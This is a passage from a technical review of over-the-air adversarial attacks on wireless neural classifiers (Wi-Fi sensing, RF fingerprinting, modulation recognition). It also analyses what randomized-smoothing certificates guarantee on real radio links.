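In this room, Gaussian noise and an ordinary universal perturbation each lowered the SNR by about 2 dB. Liu and colleagues had designed that perturbation for the network without allowing for the channel or for timing and frequency errors. All three had the same limit on peak strength. Noise with a limited peak tends to have less average power than an optimized perturbation, so the comparison with noise may somewhat favour the attack.

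Liu and colleagues then removed parts of their method one at a time. Without knowledge of the attacker's channel, the attack lost 59.5% of its effect, leaving 1.6 to 1.7 dB. Without tolerance to timing and frequency errors, it lost only 7.5%, probably because FIRE corrects such errors before the data reaches the network. This comparison used the dataset from the transmitted experiment, but it is unclear from the paper whether the reduced versions were also sent by radio.

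Echoes can explain why channel knowledge mattered here and not in the other laboratory. FIRE works on the channel at many Wi-Fi subcarriers, and in a room with metal cupboards and whiteboards, echoes give each subcarrier a different gain. Even a delay of 50 nanoseconds would reduce the coherence bandwidth to 10 MHz, while the Wi-Fi standard in the test uses channels of at least 20 MHz. The attacker's channel is then a diagonal matrix with many different entries, as in the simulation by Kim and colleagues, but the entries differ across frequency instead of time, which is much more plausible for stationary radios.

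The simulated attackers were given this channel knowledge, whereas Liu and colleagues estimated it from the beacons that a Wi-Fi router regularly broadcasts. The beacons let the attacker estimate the channel from the router to itself, which is the same in the other direction apart from differences in the hardware. The attacker also has to correct for the router's higher transmit power, which public documents list. This method doesn't work against a receiver that never transmits, which may be the case for a regulator's monitoring receiver or an eavesdropper.

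Computing one perturbation on an inexpensive graphics processor also took an average of 13 seconds according to one part of the paper and about 30 seconds according to another. The channel between attacker and router has to stay the same for that long. If the attacker walked at 1 m/s in a room with reflections from all sides, the coherence time at 5 GHz would be about 7.5 ms by the earlier formula, less than a thousandth of the computation time. The client may move more freely because the perturbation does not depend on one particular client channel.

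Which errors matter most also depends on the target. Liu and colleagues simulated an attack on DLoc, a neural network that locates a device using four routers with 16 antennas in total. Tolerance to timing and frequency errors was the most important part of the method, and removing it reduced the attack's effect by 73.4%. They attribute this to misalignment, which becomes more serious when the perturbation has to reach several routers. The complete attack added 0.71 m to the median location error of 1.04 m, but under a looser limit on its strength than in the transmitted test.

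### Attacks on fingerprints and Wi-Fi sensing

Restuccia and colleagues trained a network to identify five radios of the same model that sent identical Wi-Fi signals. It was right 59% of the time. Five attacking devices then tried to pass as the legitimate ones. When they sent their own signals, the network classified them as the intended victim 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. When they replayed recordings of the victims, the rate rose to only 30%.

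Restuccia and colleagues conclude that the channel inevitably makes a replay less effective. It may, but their experiment does not separate the channel's effect from the faults that the eavesdropper's receiver and the attacker's transmitter add to a replayed signal. The network also recognized genuine signals only 59% of the time, so even a perfect copy would have succeeded no more often than that.

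They also trained a small filter to modify an attacker's signal until the network accepted it. With a loose limit on distortion, the success rate reached 97%, well above the rate for genuine signals, so the filter must have exploited the network's weaknesses and not just copied a fingerprint. It is unclear whether the filtered signals were transmitted again or fed straight into the network, so the 97% is weak evidence about attacks over the air.

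Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, used real signals but did not transmit their perturbations. They recorded LoRa devices, which are low-power radios for sensors, from 2 m away with a clear line of sight and nothing moving. Without an attack, their networks identified more than 92% of packets correctly. In the most demanding test, they computed a universal perturbation using different devices and a different type of network from the target's. It made the target misidentify 81.7% of packets according to the abstract, or 80.5% in the conclusion. Noise of equal strength caused the target to misidentify about 0.4% of packets.

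The perturbation was applied directly to the network's input, a spectrogram showing the signal's power at each time and frequency. An attacker would have to find a radio waveform that causes the same change, and there may not be one. The stated strength of 18 dB below the signal is also a ratio between two spectrograms, so it does not give the transmit power an attacker would need.

Ma and colleagues did imitate one practical difficulty, which is that an attacker who waits for a packet before transmitting misses its beginning. They left the first part of each packet unperturbed and added delays of up to a millisecond. The attack still worked better than a continuous, unaligned perturbation, so timing seems to matter more for this target than for the modulation classifier.

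In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) attack a model that finds drones in spectrogram images. They note that converting a digital perturbation into a radio signal can introduce synchronization errors and interference, so they optimize the transmitted I/Q waveform directly. They describe this as the first physical attack on detectors of this kind.

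Attacks on Wi-Fi sensing and localization face a similar problem, because the network's input is a channel measurement. In *Over-The-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Wi-Fi Fingerprinting*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2023) call it impractical to add perturbations directly to those measurements. In *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation* (2024), the attacker instead alters the preamble of a Wi-Fi packet, which the receiver measures as part of the channel. The alteration multiplies the true channel, so this attacker, like a transmitter that perturbs its own signal, can produce a chosen relative change without knowing the channel.

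### What a transmitted attack can establish

A successful attack over a real link proves that a harmful perturbation can survive that link. The accuracy measured under the attack is also an upper limit on the classifier's worst-case accuracy, since the most harmful perturbation of the same strength must do at least as much damage. The test does not show how much more damage a better attack would do, and a failed attack does not prove that the classifier is safe.

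The experiments suggest that stronger attacks were possible. In simulations by Sandler and colleagues, class-specific perturbations did more damage than PGD at low strengths. A perturbation optimized for one window should do at least as much damage as one shared by a whole class, so their PGD attack cannot have found the worst case. Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the network's exact input. With a peak limit of 30%, this attacker lowered the SNR of FIRE's prediction by 11.0 dB, compared with 7.8 dB for their practical attack.

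A large number of measurements can also make a result seem to apply more widely than it does. Liu and colleagues collected 128,000 channel estimates per method, 8,000 at each of 16 client positions. The estimates at one position all describe nearly the same stationary channel, and the attacker stayed in one place throughout. FIRE's training data came from the same room. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about that room than about the other rooms where such a system might operate.

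Every transmitted signal passed through a real amplifier, so the results include any distortion the amplifiers caused. But none of the three papers in the table reports deliberately driving an amplifier into compression, and none used moving radios. Two of the main impairments of a satellite or vehicle link therefore remain untested.

None of the three evaluates a certified defence either. Sandler and colleagues test no defence at all. They mention an earlier proposal to use randomized smoothing, which is used mainly for its theoretical guarantee, but they group it with defences that have no such guarantee. *Magmaw*, presented at the NDSS 2025 security conference, describes real-time attacks by software radio on learned communication systems and reports significant damage despite widely used defences.

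Liu and colleagues tried adversarial training on FIRE. With a peak limit of 30%, the attack reduced the original network's prediction from 17.8 to 10.2 dB. The retrained network kept 14.1 dB under attack, recovering about half of the loss, but training took about 125 minutes instead of 5. They don't report how the retrained network performs without an attack, so the effect of retraining on normal operation is unknown, and they leave formal guarantees to future work.

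A hardware test of a certified defence would also need to measure the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation in the classifier's input, after the channel and the receiver's scaling. These papers do not report this norm, and transmit power alone cannot show whether an attack stayed within the certified radius.

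## What randomized smoothing guarantees on a radio link

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every perturbation up to a stated size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard proof for randomized smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They developed it for images, but it applies equally to a window of I/Q samples because it treats the input as a list of numbers.

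The method starts from any existing classifier f, the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier g from it:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

In words, g gives the label that f would choose most often if it saw endless copies of the window x, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each of the 256 numbers. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

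R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, a Gaussian variable is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean with probability 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. If only p_A is known, p_B could be as high as 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For a fixed p_A, the radius grows with σ, but more noise also makes the classifier's predictions vary more, which lowers p_A.

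The theorem assumes nothing about how f works, so f can be a network of any size.

### Why a small perturbation cannot overturn the vote

Suppose f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a window "QPSK". An attacker who adds δ to the window shifts every noisy copy by δ. f then labels some of the copies differently, and the proof gives an upper limit on the share of the vote that can change.

The worst possible f turns out to be a very simple one. It answers "QPSK" on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and something else on the other side. Only the noise along δ then matters, so the problem has a single dimension. The boundary lies 1.28σ from the window, and the perturbation brings the cloud closer to it by ‖δ‖. The share of "QPSK" votes falls to

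Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half until ‖δ‖ reaches 1.28σ. Any other classifier with the same 90% keeps at least this share. The flat boundary also shows that nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A alone, since for this classifier the label really does change just beyond R. A real network may tolerate more.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result in terms of slopes. Averaging over noise flattens the classifier's output, so Φ⁻¹ of each class probability can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The gap between these values for the top two classes then shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing the gap by this rate gives R.

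The noise is much stronger than the perturbations it protects against. For an input of 256 numbers, its norm is about 16σ, while the radius in this example is 1.28σ. The noise therefore has more than 150 times the energy of the largest perturbation the theorem covers.

### Predicting a class and certifying a radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the receiver has to estimate it by classifying a finite number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues give separate procedures for finding the label and the radius.

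The prediction procedure counts the votes, tests whether the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by more than chance would explain, and abstains if it isn't. Kim and colleagues used this test on an attacked 64-QAM window. The classifier labelled 14 of 20 noisy copies correctly and the other 6 as "16-QAM". A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven 11.5% of the time, so the receiver abstained at the 95% confidence level. On another attacked window all 20 votes were correct, and Kim and colleagues call the defence certified with 95% confidence. The test shows only that "64-QAM" is very probably the smoothed classifier's answer for that window, and it doesn't provide a radius.

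The certification procedure chooses the class from a small batch of votes (100 in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues). It then draws a larger, separate batch and computes a lower bound on p_A that holds with confidence 1 − α. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound); otherwise it abstains.

For example, take a window scaled to unit energy and noise with σ = 0.01, which is about 16 dB weaker than the window. With α = 0.001, different votes in the second batch give the following:

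| Votes for "QPSK" | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 5,100 of 10,000 | 0.494 | none (abstains) |
| 90 of 100 | 0.775 | 0.0076 |
| 9,000 of 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.0123 |
| 10,000 of 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.0320 |

The last row shows the largest radius that 10,000 votes can certify at this confidence, about 3.2σ, even if f would label every possible input "QPSK". Certifying a radius of 4σ would take roughly 220,000 unanimous votes.

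A perturbation 20 dB below the signal, the strength recommended for benchmarks, has a norm of about 0.1 on a clean window of unit energy, eight times the radius in the third row. To certify a radius of 0.1 with 10,000 unanimous votes, a receiver would need to add noise with σ = 0.031, which has a quarter of the window's energy.

Voting also takes a lot of computation. At one million samples a second, a receiver collects about 7,800 windows of 128 samples a second, so certifying each one with 10,000 votes would take 78 million classifications a second. Prediction needs far fewer votes. A network built to have a known Lipschitz constant L (the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs) needs no votes. According to Brau and colleagues, its certified radius is the gap between its top two scores divided by √2·L, which can be computed in one pass through the network.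 Unlike smoothing, this approach restricts the network's design.

An attacker can also exploit abstention. A perturbation slightly smaller than R may leave the correct class with just over half the votes, and the prediction procedure will then often abstain. The theorem still holds because the smoothed classifier's output has not changed, but the receiver gets no label. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the correct class keeps a clear majority.

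### From the received signal back to the transmitter

On a radio link, the centre of the certified region is the window that would arrive without an attack, r₀ = Hₜx + n. An attack changes it to r₀ + Hₐδ. The theorem therefore guarantees the same label for every perturbation with

‖Hₐδ‖₂ < R

The guarantee depends on the channel only through the norm of the perturbation that reaches the receiver. If that norm is below the certified radius R, the attacker cannot change the smoothed classifier's prediction, even if they know the network, the channel and the exact signal. This holds even when echoes or an overdriven amplifier at the attacker's end have distorted the perturbation. Knowing the channel helps the attacker only to deliver more energy, until the received norm exceeds R. Beyond R the guarantee no longer applies, and the direction of the perturbation may matter again.

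A receiver under attack cannot observe r₀, so it has to compute the radius at the attacked window. This radius is still useful because the distance between two windows is the same in both directions. If the perturbation's norm was smaller than this radius, the smoothed classifier would have given the same label without the attack. The receiver cannot determine from the certificate whether the perturbation was that small.

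Converting R into transmitted energy requires the channel gain. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, amplitude falls with distance to the power 2.7, which gives a gain of 0.002 at 10 m, leaving out fading and shadowing. To deliver a perturbation with norm 0.0123, the attacker must send one with norm 0.0123/0.002, or about 6.2, which has 38 times the energy of the received window. But exponents of this size normally describe the loss of power, so the table gives both readings, with energies as multiples of the window's energy.

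| Attacker's distance | Energy needed if amplitude falls as d^−2.7 | Energy needed if power falls as d^−2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 38 | 0.076 |
| 5 m | 0.90 | 0.012 |
| 2 m | 0.0064 | 0.00098 |
| 1 m | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |

Under the amplitude reading, halving the distance cuts the energy an attack needs by a factor of 42, and moving from 10 m to 1 m cuts it by a factor of about 250,000. The margin at 10 m comes almost entirely from the distance, so an attacker can remove it by moving closer to the receiver. Fading can also reduce the margin. If each of the 128 samples has its own Rayleigh gain, as the simulation seems to assume, an attacker who knows the gains can put all the energy into the sample with the strongest one. On average, this reduces the 38 to about 7.

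Even this margin holds only if the attacker's signal alone loses power on the way. In practice, the legitimate signal also arrives weak, and the receiver amplifies it before classification. Suppose the transmitter's and attacker's paths both have a gain of 0.002. Amplifying by 500 restores both the signal and the perturbation, so the attacker needs only 0.00015 of the transmitter's energy, or 38 dB less. Distance therefore protects the receiver only to the extent that the attacker's path loses more power than the transmitter's.

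Distance makes no difference when the transmitter perturbs its own signal. An eavesdropper with this certified radius would be safe from perturbations at least 38 dB below the signal. Tests by Flowers and colleagues and by Sandler and colleagues used perturbations only 4 to 14 dB below it.

### Changes in the legitimate channel

The guarantee covers what an attacker adds to r₀, but a change in the legitimate channel Hₜ shifts r₀ itself, possibly by much more than R.

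Consider a frequency offset of 0.001 cycles per sample and a signal of constant amplitude. Over 128 samples the phase turns through Θ = 2π × 0.001 × 128 = 0.80 radians, or 46 degrees. A sample that turns by an angle θ moves by 2 sin(θ/2) times its amplitude. Averaging the square of this distance over the window gives a relative displacement of

√(2 − 2 sin Θ/Θ) ≈ 0.46

The window therefore moves by about 46% of its norm. Part of this is a constant phase shift, which may not affect the classifier's output. Rotating the whole window back by Θ/2, the best single angle, reduces the displacement to √(2 − 2 sin(Θ/2)/(Θ/2)), or about 23% of the norm, which is still 19 times the radius of 0.0123.

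More smoothing noise would not solve this. Certifying a radius of 0.23 with 10,000 unanimous votes requires σ = 0.072, which gives the noise about 1.3 times the window's energy. At a radius of 0.46, the noise would have more than five times the window's energy. The radius of 0.0123 covers a constant phase rotation of only 0.7 degrees, or a frequency offset of about 26 Hz at one million samples a second. At 2.4 GHz, a person jogging at 3.3 m/s causes a Doppler shift of that size.

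A frequency offset may leave the label unchanged despite these small numbers. It displaces the window in one particular direction, and a network trained on rotated signals may handle that easily. The ℓ2 certificate has to allow for the worst direction, so it can't take this into account. Smoothing over frequency offsets instead of adding noise to the samples gives a different guarantee.

The theorem still holds at the shifted window. The receiver can draw new votes there and compute a new radius within which the label is stable, but that label may be wrong. If an offset causes the base classifier to label QPSK as another class, the smoothed classifier may give that class a large radius. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true label at the time of use, as Brau and colleagues point out.

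Certified accuracy is the share of test windows whose predicted label is both correct and certified to a stated radius. The experimenter can check correctness because the true labels are known. The result applies to the channels in the test set and may not hold on other channels.

### Processing before the noise

The certified radius applies to the signal at the point where software adds the smoothing noise, after the receiver has processed it. Converting that radius to one at the antenna requires knowing how much the processing can amplify a difference between two signals.

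Let T be the processing, with Lipschitz constant L, so that ‖T(r) − T(r′)‖ ≤ L‖r − r′‖ for any two windows r and r′. Suppose the smoothed classifier has certified radius R at T(r). If ‖r − r′‖ < R/L, then T(r) and T(r′) are less than R apart, so the classifier gives them the same label. The certified radius at the antenna is therefore at least R/L. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a low-pass filter in front of a modulation classifier. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) uses the same argument for noise added between the layers of an image network.

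If the noise comes before the filter, the filter is part of the base classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so R applies to the unfiltered samples without correction. Digital processing can go on either side of the noise, but analog hardware has to come before it, because adding noise before the amplifier would mean sending the same signal through it thousands of times.

For a linear filter, L is the largest gain at any frequency. A low-pass filter that passes low frequencies unchanged has L = 1, so the rule gives no larger radius than before, although perturbations at the blocked frequencies would need far more energy to do harm. An equalizer that multiplies a faded frequency by 5 has L = 5, which divides the radius by 5. Halving the signal before adding the noise has the same result as doubling σ, because the noise is then twice as strong relative to the signal. The apparent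 doubling of the radius from L = 0.5 comes from this stronger relative noise. Zeng and colleagues make the corresponding point about their encoders.

Under this rule, amplifier compression without phase distortion does not reduce the certified radius. Compression changes the amplitude of each sample from A to g(A). It multiplies a small change along the sample's direction by the slope g′(A), and a small change at right angles to it by g(A)/A. For the Rapp curve with unit gain for weak signals, neither factor exceeds 1. At the saturation amplitude, with p = 2, they are 0.42 and 0.84. So L is at most 1 and the radius at the antenna is at least R, even though the signal and the perturbation no longer add separately inside the amplifier. The perturbation's norm must then include everything that enters the amplifier, including strong signals at other frequencies.

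Some amplifiers also shift the phase by an amount that depends on the signal's strength. Two samples with slightly different amplitudes then come out with different phases, which can increase the distance between them. If the phase shift is ψ(A), a small change in amplitude along the sample's direction also produces a sideways change of g(A)ψ′(A) per unit of amplitude. With the same Rapp curve, if the phase at saturation changes at a rate of one radian per A_sat of amplitude, the greatest magnification there is 1.23, so the certified radius at the antenna is at least 19% smaller than R. At half that rate, compression outweighs the phase distortion and the magnification at this amplitude stays below 1. L is the maximum magnification over all amplitudes the amplifier may receive, so measuring at a single level is not enough to determine it.

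Rounding in the converter has no finite L, because a tiny change can move a measurement to the next level, but its effect can still be bounded directly. Rounding shifts each number by at most q/2, where q is the converter's step size. It therefore adds at most 16q to the distance between two windows of 256 numbers, and the radius before the converter is at least R − 16q. If the converter's range extends to four times the root-mean-square value on either side of zero, a 12-bit converter reduces the radius of 0.0123 by 0.002 for a window of unit energy. An 8-bit converter reduces it by 0.031, which is more than the whole radius, so no guarantee remains. These figures assume the worst case, in which every rounding error increases the distance between the windows.

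When several steps follow each other, multiplying their constants gives a safe value for L, but it is often far too high because the steps rarely all magnify the same difference. Too low a value is more dangerous because the certificate then gives an unproven radius. Brau and colleagues point out that a common numerical method produces this error because it approaches the constant from below. Testing a receiver with sample signals can also give too low a value, because the tests may miss the signal that the hardware magnifies most.

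### Gain control on weak signals

Automatic gain control amplifies weak signals so that the classifier receives about the same signal level each time. In its simplest form, it divides each window by its own norm, T(r) = r/‖r‖. It therefore multiplies a window with a norm of 0.01 by 100, along with any perturbation on it. This gain grows without limit as the norm approaches zero, so no single L bounds it for all windows. Brau and colleagues note the same problem in layer normalization, a standard step in transformer networks, where the gain grows without limit as the variation in the input approaches zero.

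A certificate is still possible for each window separately. A perturbation whose norm is a fraction ρ of the window's norm can turn the window's direction by at most the angle whose sine is ρ. Working out the distance between the two scaled windows gives a radius before gain control of

R_antenna = ‖r‖ R √(1 − R²/4)

which is practically ‖r‖R when R is small. The guarantee therefore has a fixed strength relative to the window. With R = 0.0123 it covers perturbations up to 38 dB below the window, whether the window is strong or weak. If the signal fades by 20 dB and noise is negligible, the permitted perturbation also becomes 20 dB weaker. An attacker whose own channel has not faded then needs only a hundredth of the previous energy to exceed it.

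The window's norm includes noise as well as signal. At an SNR of 10 dB, the window has 11 times the energy of its noise, so this certificate's limit of 38 dB below the window is about 28 dB below the noise. A perturbation can therefore be weak enough for the noise to hide it and still be much too strong for the certificate to cover.

If the design allows adding the smoothing noise before gain control, the radius formula does not include ‖r‖. This does not help weak signals, because the same noise now overwhelms them and splits the classifier's votes. Real gain control also reacts to earlier samples, so an attacker could send a strong burst just before a window and change the scale of the whole window without adding energy inside it. A radius that counts only the perturbation within the window does not cover this attack.

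### How audio researchers ran into the same problem

Audio classifiers process recordings in much the same way, with gain adjustment, clipping and conversion to a spectrum. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) examined how these steps affect certificates. They tested one network design on short spoken commands and environmental sounds, with 10,000 votes per clip and α = 0.001.

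At σ = 0.0025, both datasets had a median certified radius of 0.007996. A perturbation of that size has 84 dB less energy than a typical spoken command and 91 dB less than a typical environmental sound. The 7 dB difference is entirely due to clip length. The clips had the same average power, but the environmental sounds lasted five seconds and the commands one, so the environmental sounds had five times the energy.

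The medians are equal because each is 3.2σ, the largest radius that 10,000 unanimous votes can certify, so they reflect the number of votes and not how robust the classifier is. Windows of 128 and 1,024 I/Q samples at equal average power would differ in the same way, by 9 dB. A radius for a radio classifier therefore needs to be reported with the window's length and scaling.

Park and colleagues also tried adding the noise to the log-mel spectrum, a logarithmic measure of the energy in each frequency band, instead of the waveform. At σ = 0.02, the share of environmental sounds with a correct label and a nonzero radius was 65.5% with noise on the waveform and 68.4% with noise on the spectrum. These figures are not comparable, because the spectrum result certifies changes in the spectrum, and a ball of spectra does not correspond to a ball of waveforms. The same problem affects radio spectrograms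 and ratios between neighbouring subcarriers, which can change enormously when the denominator is close to zero. A plain Fourier transform avoids it because, with suitable scaling, it preserves all distances.

Clipping each noisy waveform at ±1 lowered the share of correct, certified spoken commands from 92.3% to 80.1%. Clipping changed the waveform about 270 times as much as the added noise did. The reported radii and decibel figures imply that the recordings had a root-mean-square amplitude of 1, so a limit of ±1 must have cut off many peaks even without noise. The certificates remain valid and cover the same ball of perturbations, but they apply to a classifier that includes the clipping. Park and colleagues' own mathematical analysis supports this, although in one passage they describe the effect as a change in the set of perturbations covered.

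They recommend stating where the noise enters, how the system sets the gain, what happens after the noise is added, and how large the radius is relative to the signal. All of this applies to radio, but an over-the-air claim also requires stating the gain between the attacker's antenna and the point where the noise enters.

### Whether channel noise can do the smoothing

The randomized smoothing theorem applies to the class that the classifier outputs most often when Gaussian noise is added to the signal many times. Received signals already contain noise, as Kim and colleagues remark, and receiver noise is close to Gaussian. But each reception contains only one sample of that noise, so the classifier gives only one output, which may not be the most frequent class.

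Copying the received window 10,000 times doesn't help, because all the copies contain the same channel noise. If the receiver adds its own noise to each copy, the votes measure how f behaves around that one received window, and only the added noise counts towards σ in the formula for R. The next window has new channel noise but normally carries different data too. A vote over channel noise would require the transmitter to repeat the same samples many times over an unchanged channel.

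Channel noise does provide a weaker guarantee. The formula from the proof gives the smallest possible probability that a single noisy reception still gets the correct label:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Hₐδ‖/σₙ)

Here p is the probability of a correct label without an attack, averaged over the noise, and σₙ is the standard deviation of the channel noise in each of the 256 numbers. If p = 0.9, the probability of a correct label is still at least 61% under a received perturbation of norm σₙ, and at least 24% under one of norm 2σₙ. At 61%, the majority of many independent votes would almost always be right, but a receiver with a single reception may be wrong up to 39% of the time and cannot tell when.

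The perturbations this bound covers are also very weak. A perturbation with norm σₙ has one sixteenth of the noise's norm over the whole window, so its PNR is −24 dB. At a PNR of 0 dB, the norm is 16σₙ and the guaranteed probability is practically zero.

The bound also requires the attacker to choose δ without knowing the noise, which is realistic for thermal noise because nobody can predict it in someone else's receiver. But the bound doesn't cover the strongest simulated attacks, in which Kim and colleagues let the attacker know the classifier's exact input, including the noise. If the receiver adds random noise after the signal arrives, the requirement is met even when the attacker knows everything about the received window, because the attacker can't know the random numbers that the receiver will draw next.

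## Certified accuracy measured on radio data

Few researchers have tried randomized smoothing on radio inputs. Kim and colleagues used it to protect a modulation classifier from their own attacks. Zhang and colleagues combined it with a low-pass filter in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) compared randomized smoothing with adversarial training in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*.

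| | Kim and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Gopalakrishnan and Hailes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB | RML2016.10a, −20 to 18 dB | four sets of recorded Wi-Fi channel measurements |
| Smoothing noise σ | 0.001 in the vote | 0.001 | "domain-specific", without a number |
| Votes per input | 20 | 10,000 | no number given |
| Certified radius | none | curves only | mean of 0.49 to 0.59 |
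| Certified accuracy | none | curves only | 39% to 86% |
| Channel of the legitimate signal | the dataset's mild simulated channel | the same | real rooms and devices, shared by training and test data |
| Channel of the attack | simulated Rayleigh fading | none | none, though some attacks imitate a channel's smoothness |

### Noise in training and noise in the vote

Smoothing trains the network on noisy windows so that it can classify them, then adds noise again at the receiver to collect votes. Kim and colleagues tested only the training step. They added noisy copies of each training window, retrained VT-CNN2, and measured its accuracy when it classified each attacked window once, without a vote.

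With ten copies and σ = 0.001 or 0.005, the retrained network was more accurate than the original at every perturbation strength tested. The smaller σ did better against weak perturbations and the larger one against strong ones. At σ = 0.01, the network lost accuracy against weak perturbations but gained some against strong ones. Using more copies also helped but made training take longer.

Kim and colleagues point out that VT-CNN2 has more parameters than training windows, so extra training data improves it anyway. Part of the gain probably has little to do with attacks. These accuracies are also not guaranteed, because a better attack might lower them.

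At test time they collected the 20 votes per window described earlier, which split 14 to 6 in one example and were unanimous in the other. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 11.5% of the time, so the receiver abstained in the first example. One more vote for 64-QAM would have reduced that chance to 4.1%, and the receiver would have given a label. But a class can pass this test and still have almost no certified radius. Given enough votes, a class with a true share of 51% would pass with a radius of 0.025σ.

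Twenty unanimous votes can still give a certified radius if the receiver chose the class from separate votes. At 95% confidence, the lower bound p on the winning class's share satisfies p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.861. The radius is 0.001 × Φ⁻¹(0.861), or about 0.0011. With 14 votes out of 20, the lower bound is just under one half, so there is no certified radius.

### How strong a perturbation these radii cover

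Whether a radius of 0.0011 is large depends on the norm of a window. O'Shea and West describe scaling the windows to unit energy, which would put this radius 59 dB below the window. The experiments suggest that the norm is much smaller, which would make the gap less than 59 dB.

Zhang and colleagues list how much energy their filter removed from the signal and from the perturbation, and the signal-to-perturbation energy ratio after filtering. These figures imply that the signal had on average 15.1 dB more energy than the perturbation before filtering. They limit the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to ε, which is either 0.015 or 0.03 in that part of the paper. If the listed figures come from the attack with ε = 0.015, the average window has a norm of 0.015 × 10^(15.1/20), or about 0.085. If they come from the attack with ε = 0.03, the norm is about 0.17.

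The smaller figure may arise because the program that made the dataset divided each window by the sum of its 128 amplitudes instead of the square root of its energy. A signal of constant amplitude would then have an amplitude of 1/128 in every sample and a norm of 1/√128, or 0.088. Signals whose amplitude varies would have slightly larger norms. The listed ratios follow this pattern. Before filtering, they are about 14.6 dB for the three frequency-modulated types, which have constant amplitude, and 16.0 dB for a type with several amplitude levels. If all windows had equal energy, a perturbation of fixed norm would give the same ratio for every type.

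The results of Kim and colleagues are also consistent with the windows having a small norm. Noise with σ = 0.01 has 3.5 times the energy of a window of norm 0.085, so training with it reduced accuracy, as expected. On a window of unit energy, the same noise would be 16 dB weaker than the window and should do little harm.

With a norm of 0.085 and σ = 0.001, different numbers of votes could certify at most the following radii, and only if all the votes agree.

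| Unanimous votes | Confidence | Largest radius | Strength relative to the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 0.0011 | 38 dB below |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.0032 | 28 dB below |
| 220,000 | 99.9% | 0.0040 | 27 dB below |
| 24 million | 99.9% | 0.0050 | 25 dB below |
| about 10²⁴ | 99.9% | 0.0100 | 19 dB below |

*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) gives a rounder figure of about 100,000 votes for a radius of 4σ. By either figure, extra votes soon increase the certified radius too little to justify the added computation. The perturbation recommended for benchmarks, 20 dB below the signal, has a norm of about 0.0085 here, which is too large to certify at this σ with any practical number of votes.

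*RRISE* (2026) avoids most of the voting by training a second network to predict the share of votes each class would get. A conformal calibration step then turns the predictions into radii that hold with high probability. Conformal calibration normally requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and a new radio channel would violate that condition. The vote-based certificate holds on any channel.

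### Removing high frequencies

Each symbol in RML2016.10a lasts at least eight samples, so the signals vary slowly compared with the sampling rate and their energy lies mostly at low frequencies. Zhang and colleagues found this energy mainly below index 15 in a 128-point spectrum, while FGSM and PGD perturbations spread over a much wider range. A low-pass filter should therefore remove more of the attack than of the signal.

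The filter was a second-order Butterworth, whose response is flat at low frequencies and then falls off gradually. Its cut-off was set at index 20, or about 156 kHz at one million samples a second, because this value gave the highest accuracy under the attacks tested. Using the filter in both training and testing worked better than adding it to an already trained network.

Excluding single-sideband AM, the filter removed an average of 1.2 dB of the signal and 2.4 dB of the perturbation, a modest net improvement of about 1.3 dB. Yet the complete defence, which also adds Gaussian noise, raised accuracy by an average of 19.4% under FGSM and 18.2% under PGD, presumably in percentage points. The filter may have removed the frequencies to which the network was most sensitive, or disrupted attacks designed without the filter in place.

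These averages do not show how much the noise contributed. Zhang and colleagues attribute a gain of about 20% to training on filtered signals alone and report that noise improved accuracy further. Adversarial training and training with noise both helped against the weakest attack (ε = 0.005) but not against stronger ones, where the filter still helped.

For certification, the filter can come before or after the noise. The radius needs no correction in either case, because this filter's Lipschitz constant is 1. If the noise comes first, the filter removes about two thirds of it before the window reaches the network. The votes should then agree more often, which raises certified accuracy without changing the formula. The certification curves use this order.

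Zhang and colleagues certified with 10,000 votes at α = 0.001 and found that σ = 0.001 gave the best balance of accuracy and radius. With these settings, no window can have a certified radius above 0.0032. The weakest attack in their accuracy tests had a norm of 0.005 and about 2.4 times the energy of the largest perturbation that a certificate could cover. The gains of 18% to 19% therefore come from attacks too strong for any certificate in the study to cover.

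The paper also gives 0.01 and 0.02 as example radii for measuring certified accuracy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, certified accuracy must be zero at both, because they exceed the largest radius that can be certified. Zhang and colleagues sometimes call σ the noise variance. If 0.001 were the variance, the standard deviation would be 0.032 and the largest certifiable radius about 0.10, which is above both examples. But the noise would then have 35 times the energy of a window of norm 0.085, and the classifier could do little better than guess. It therefore seems more likely that 0.001 is the standard deviation and that the two radii only illustrate the definition.

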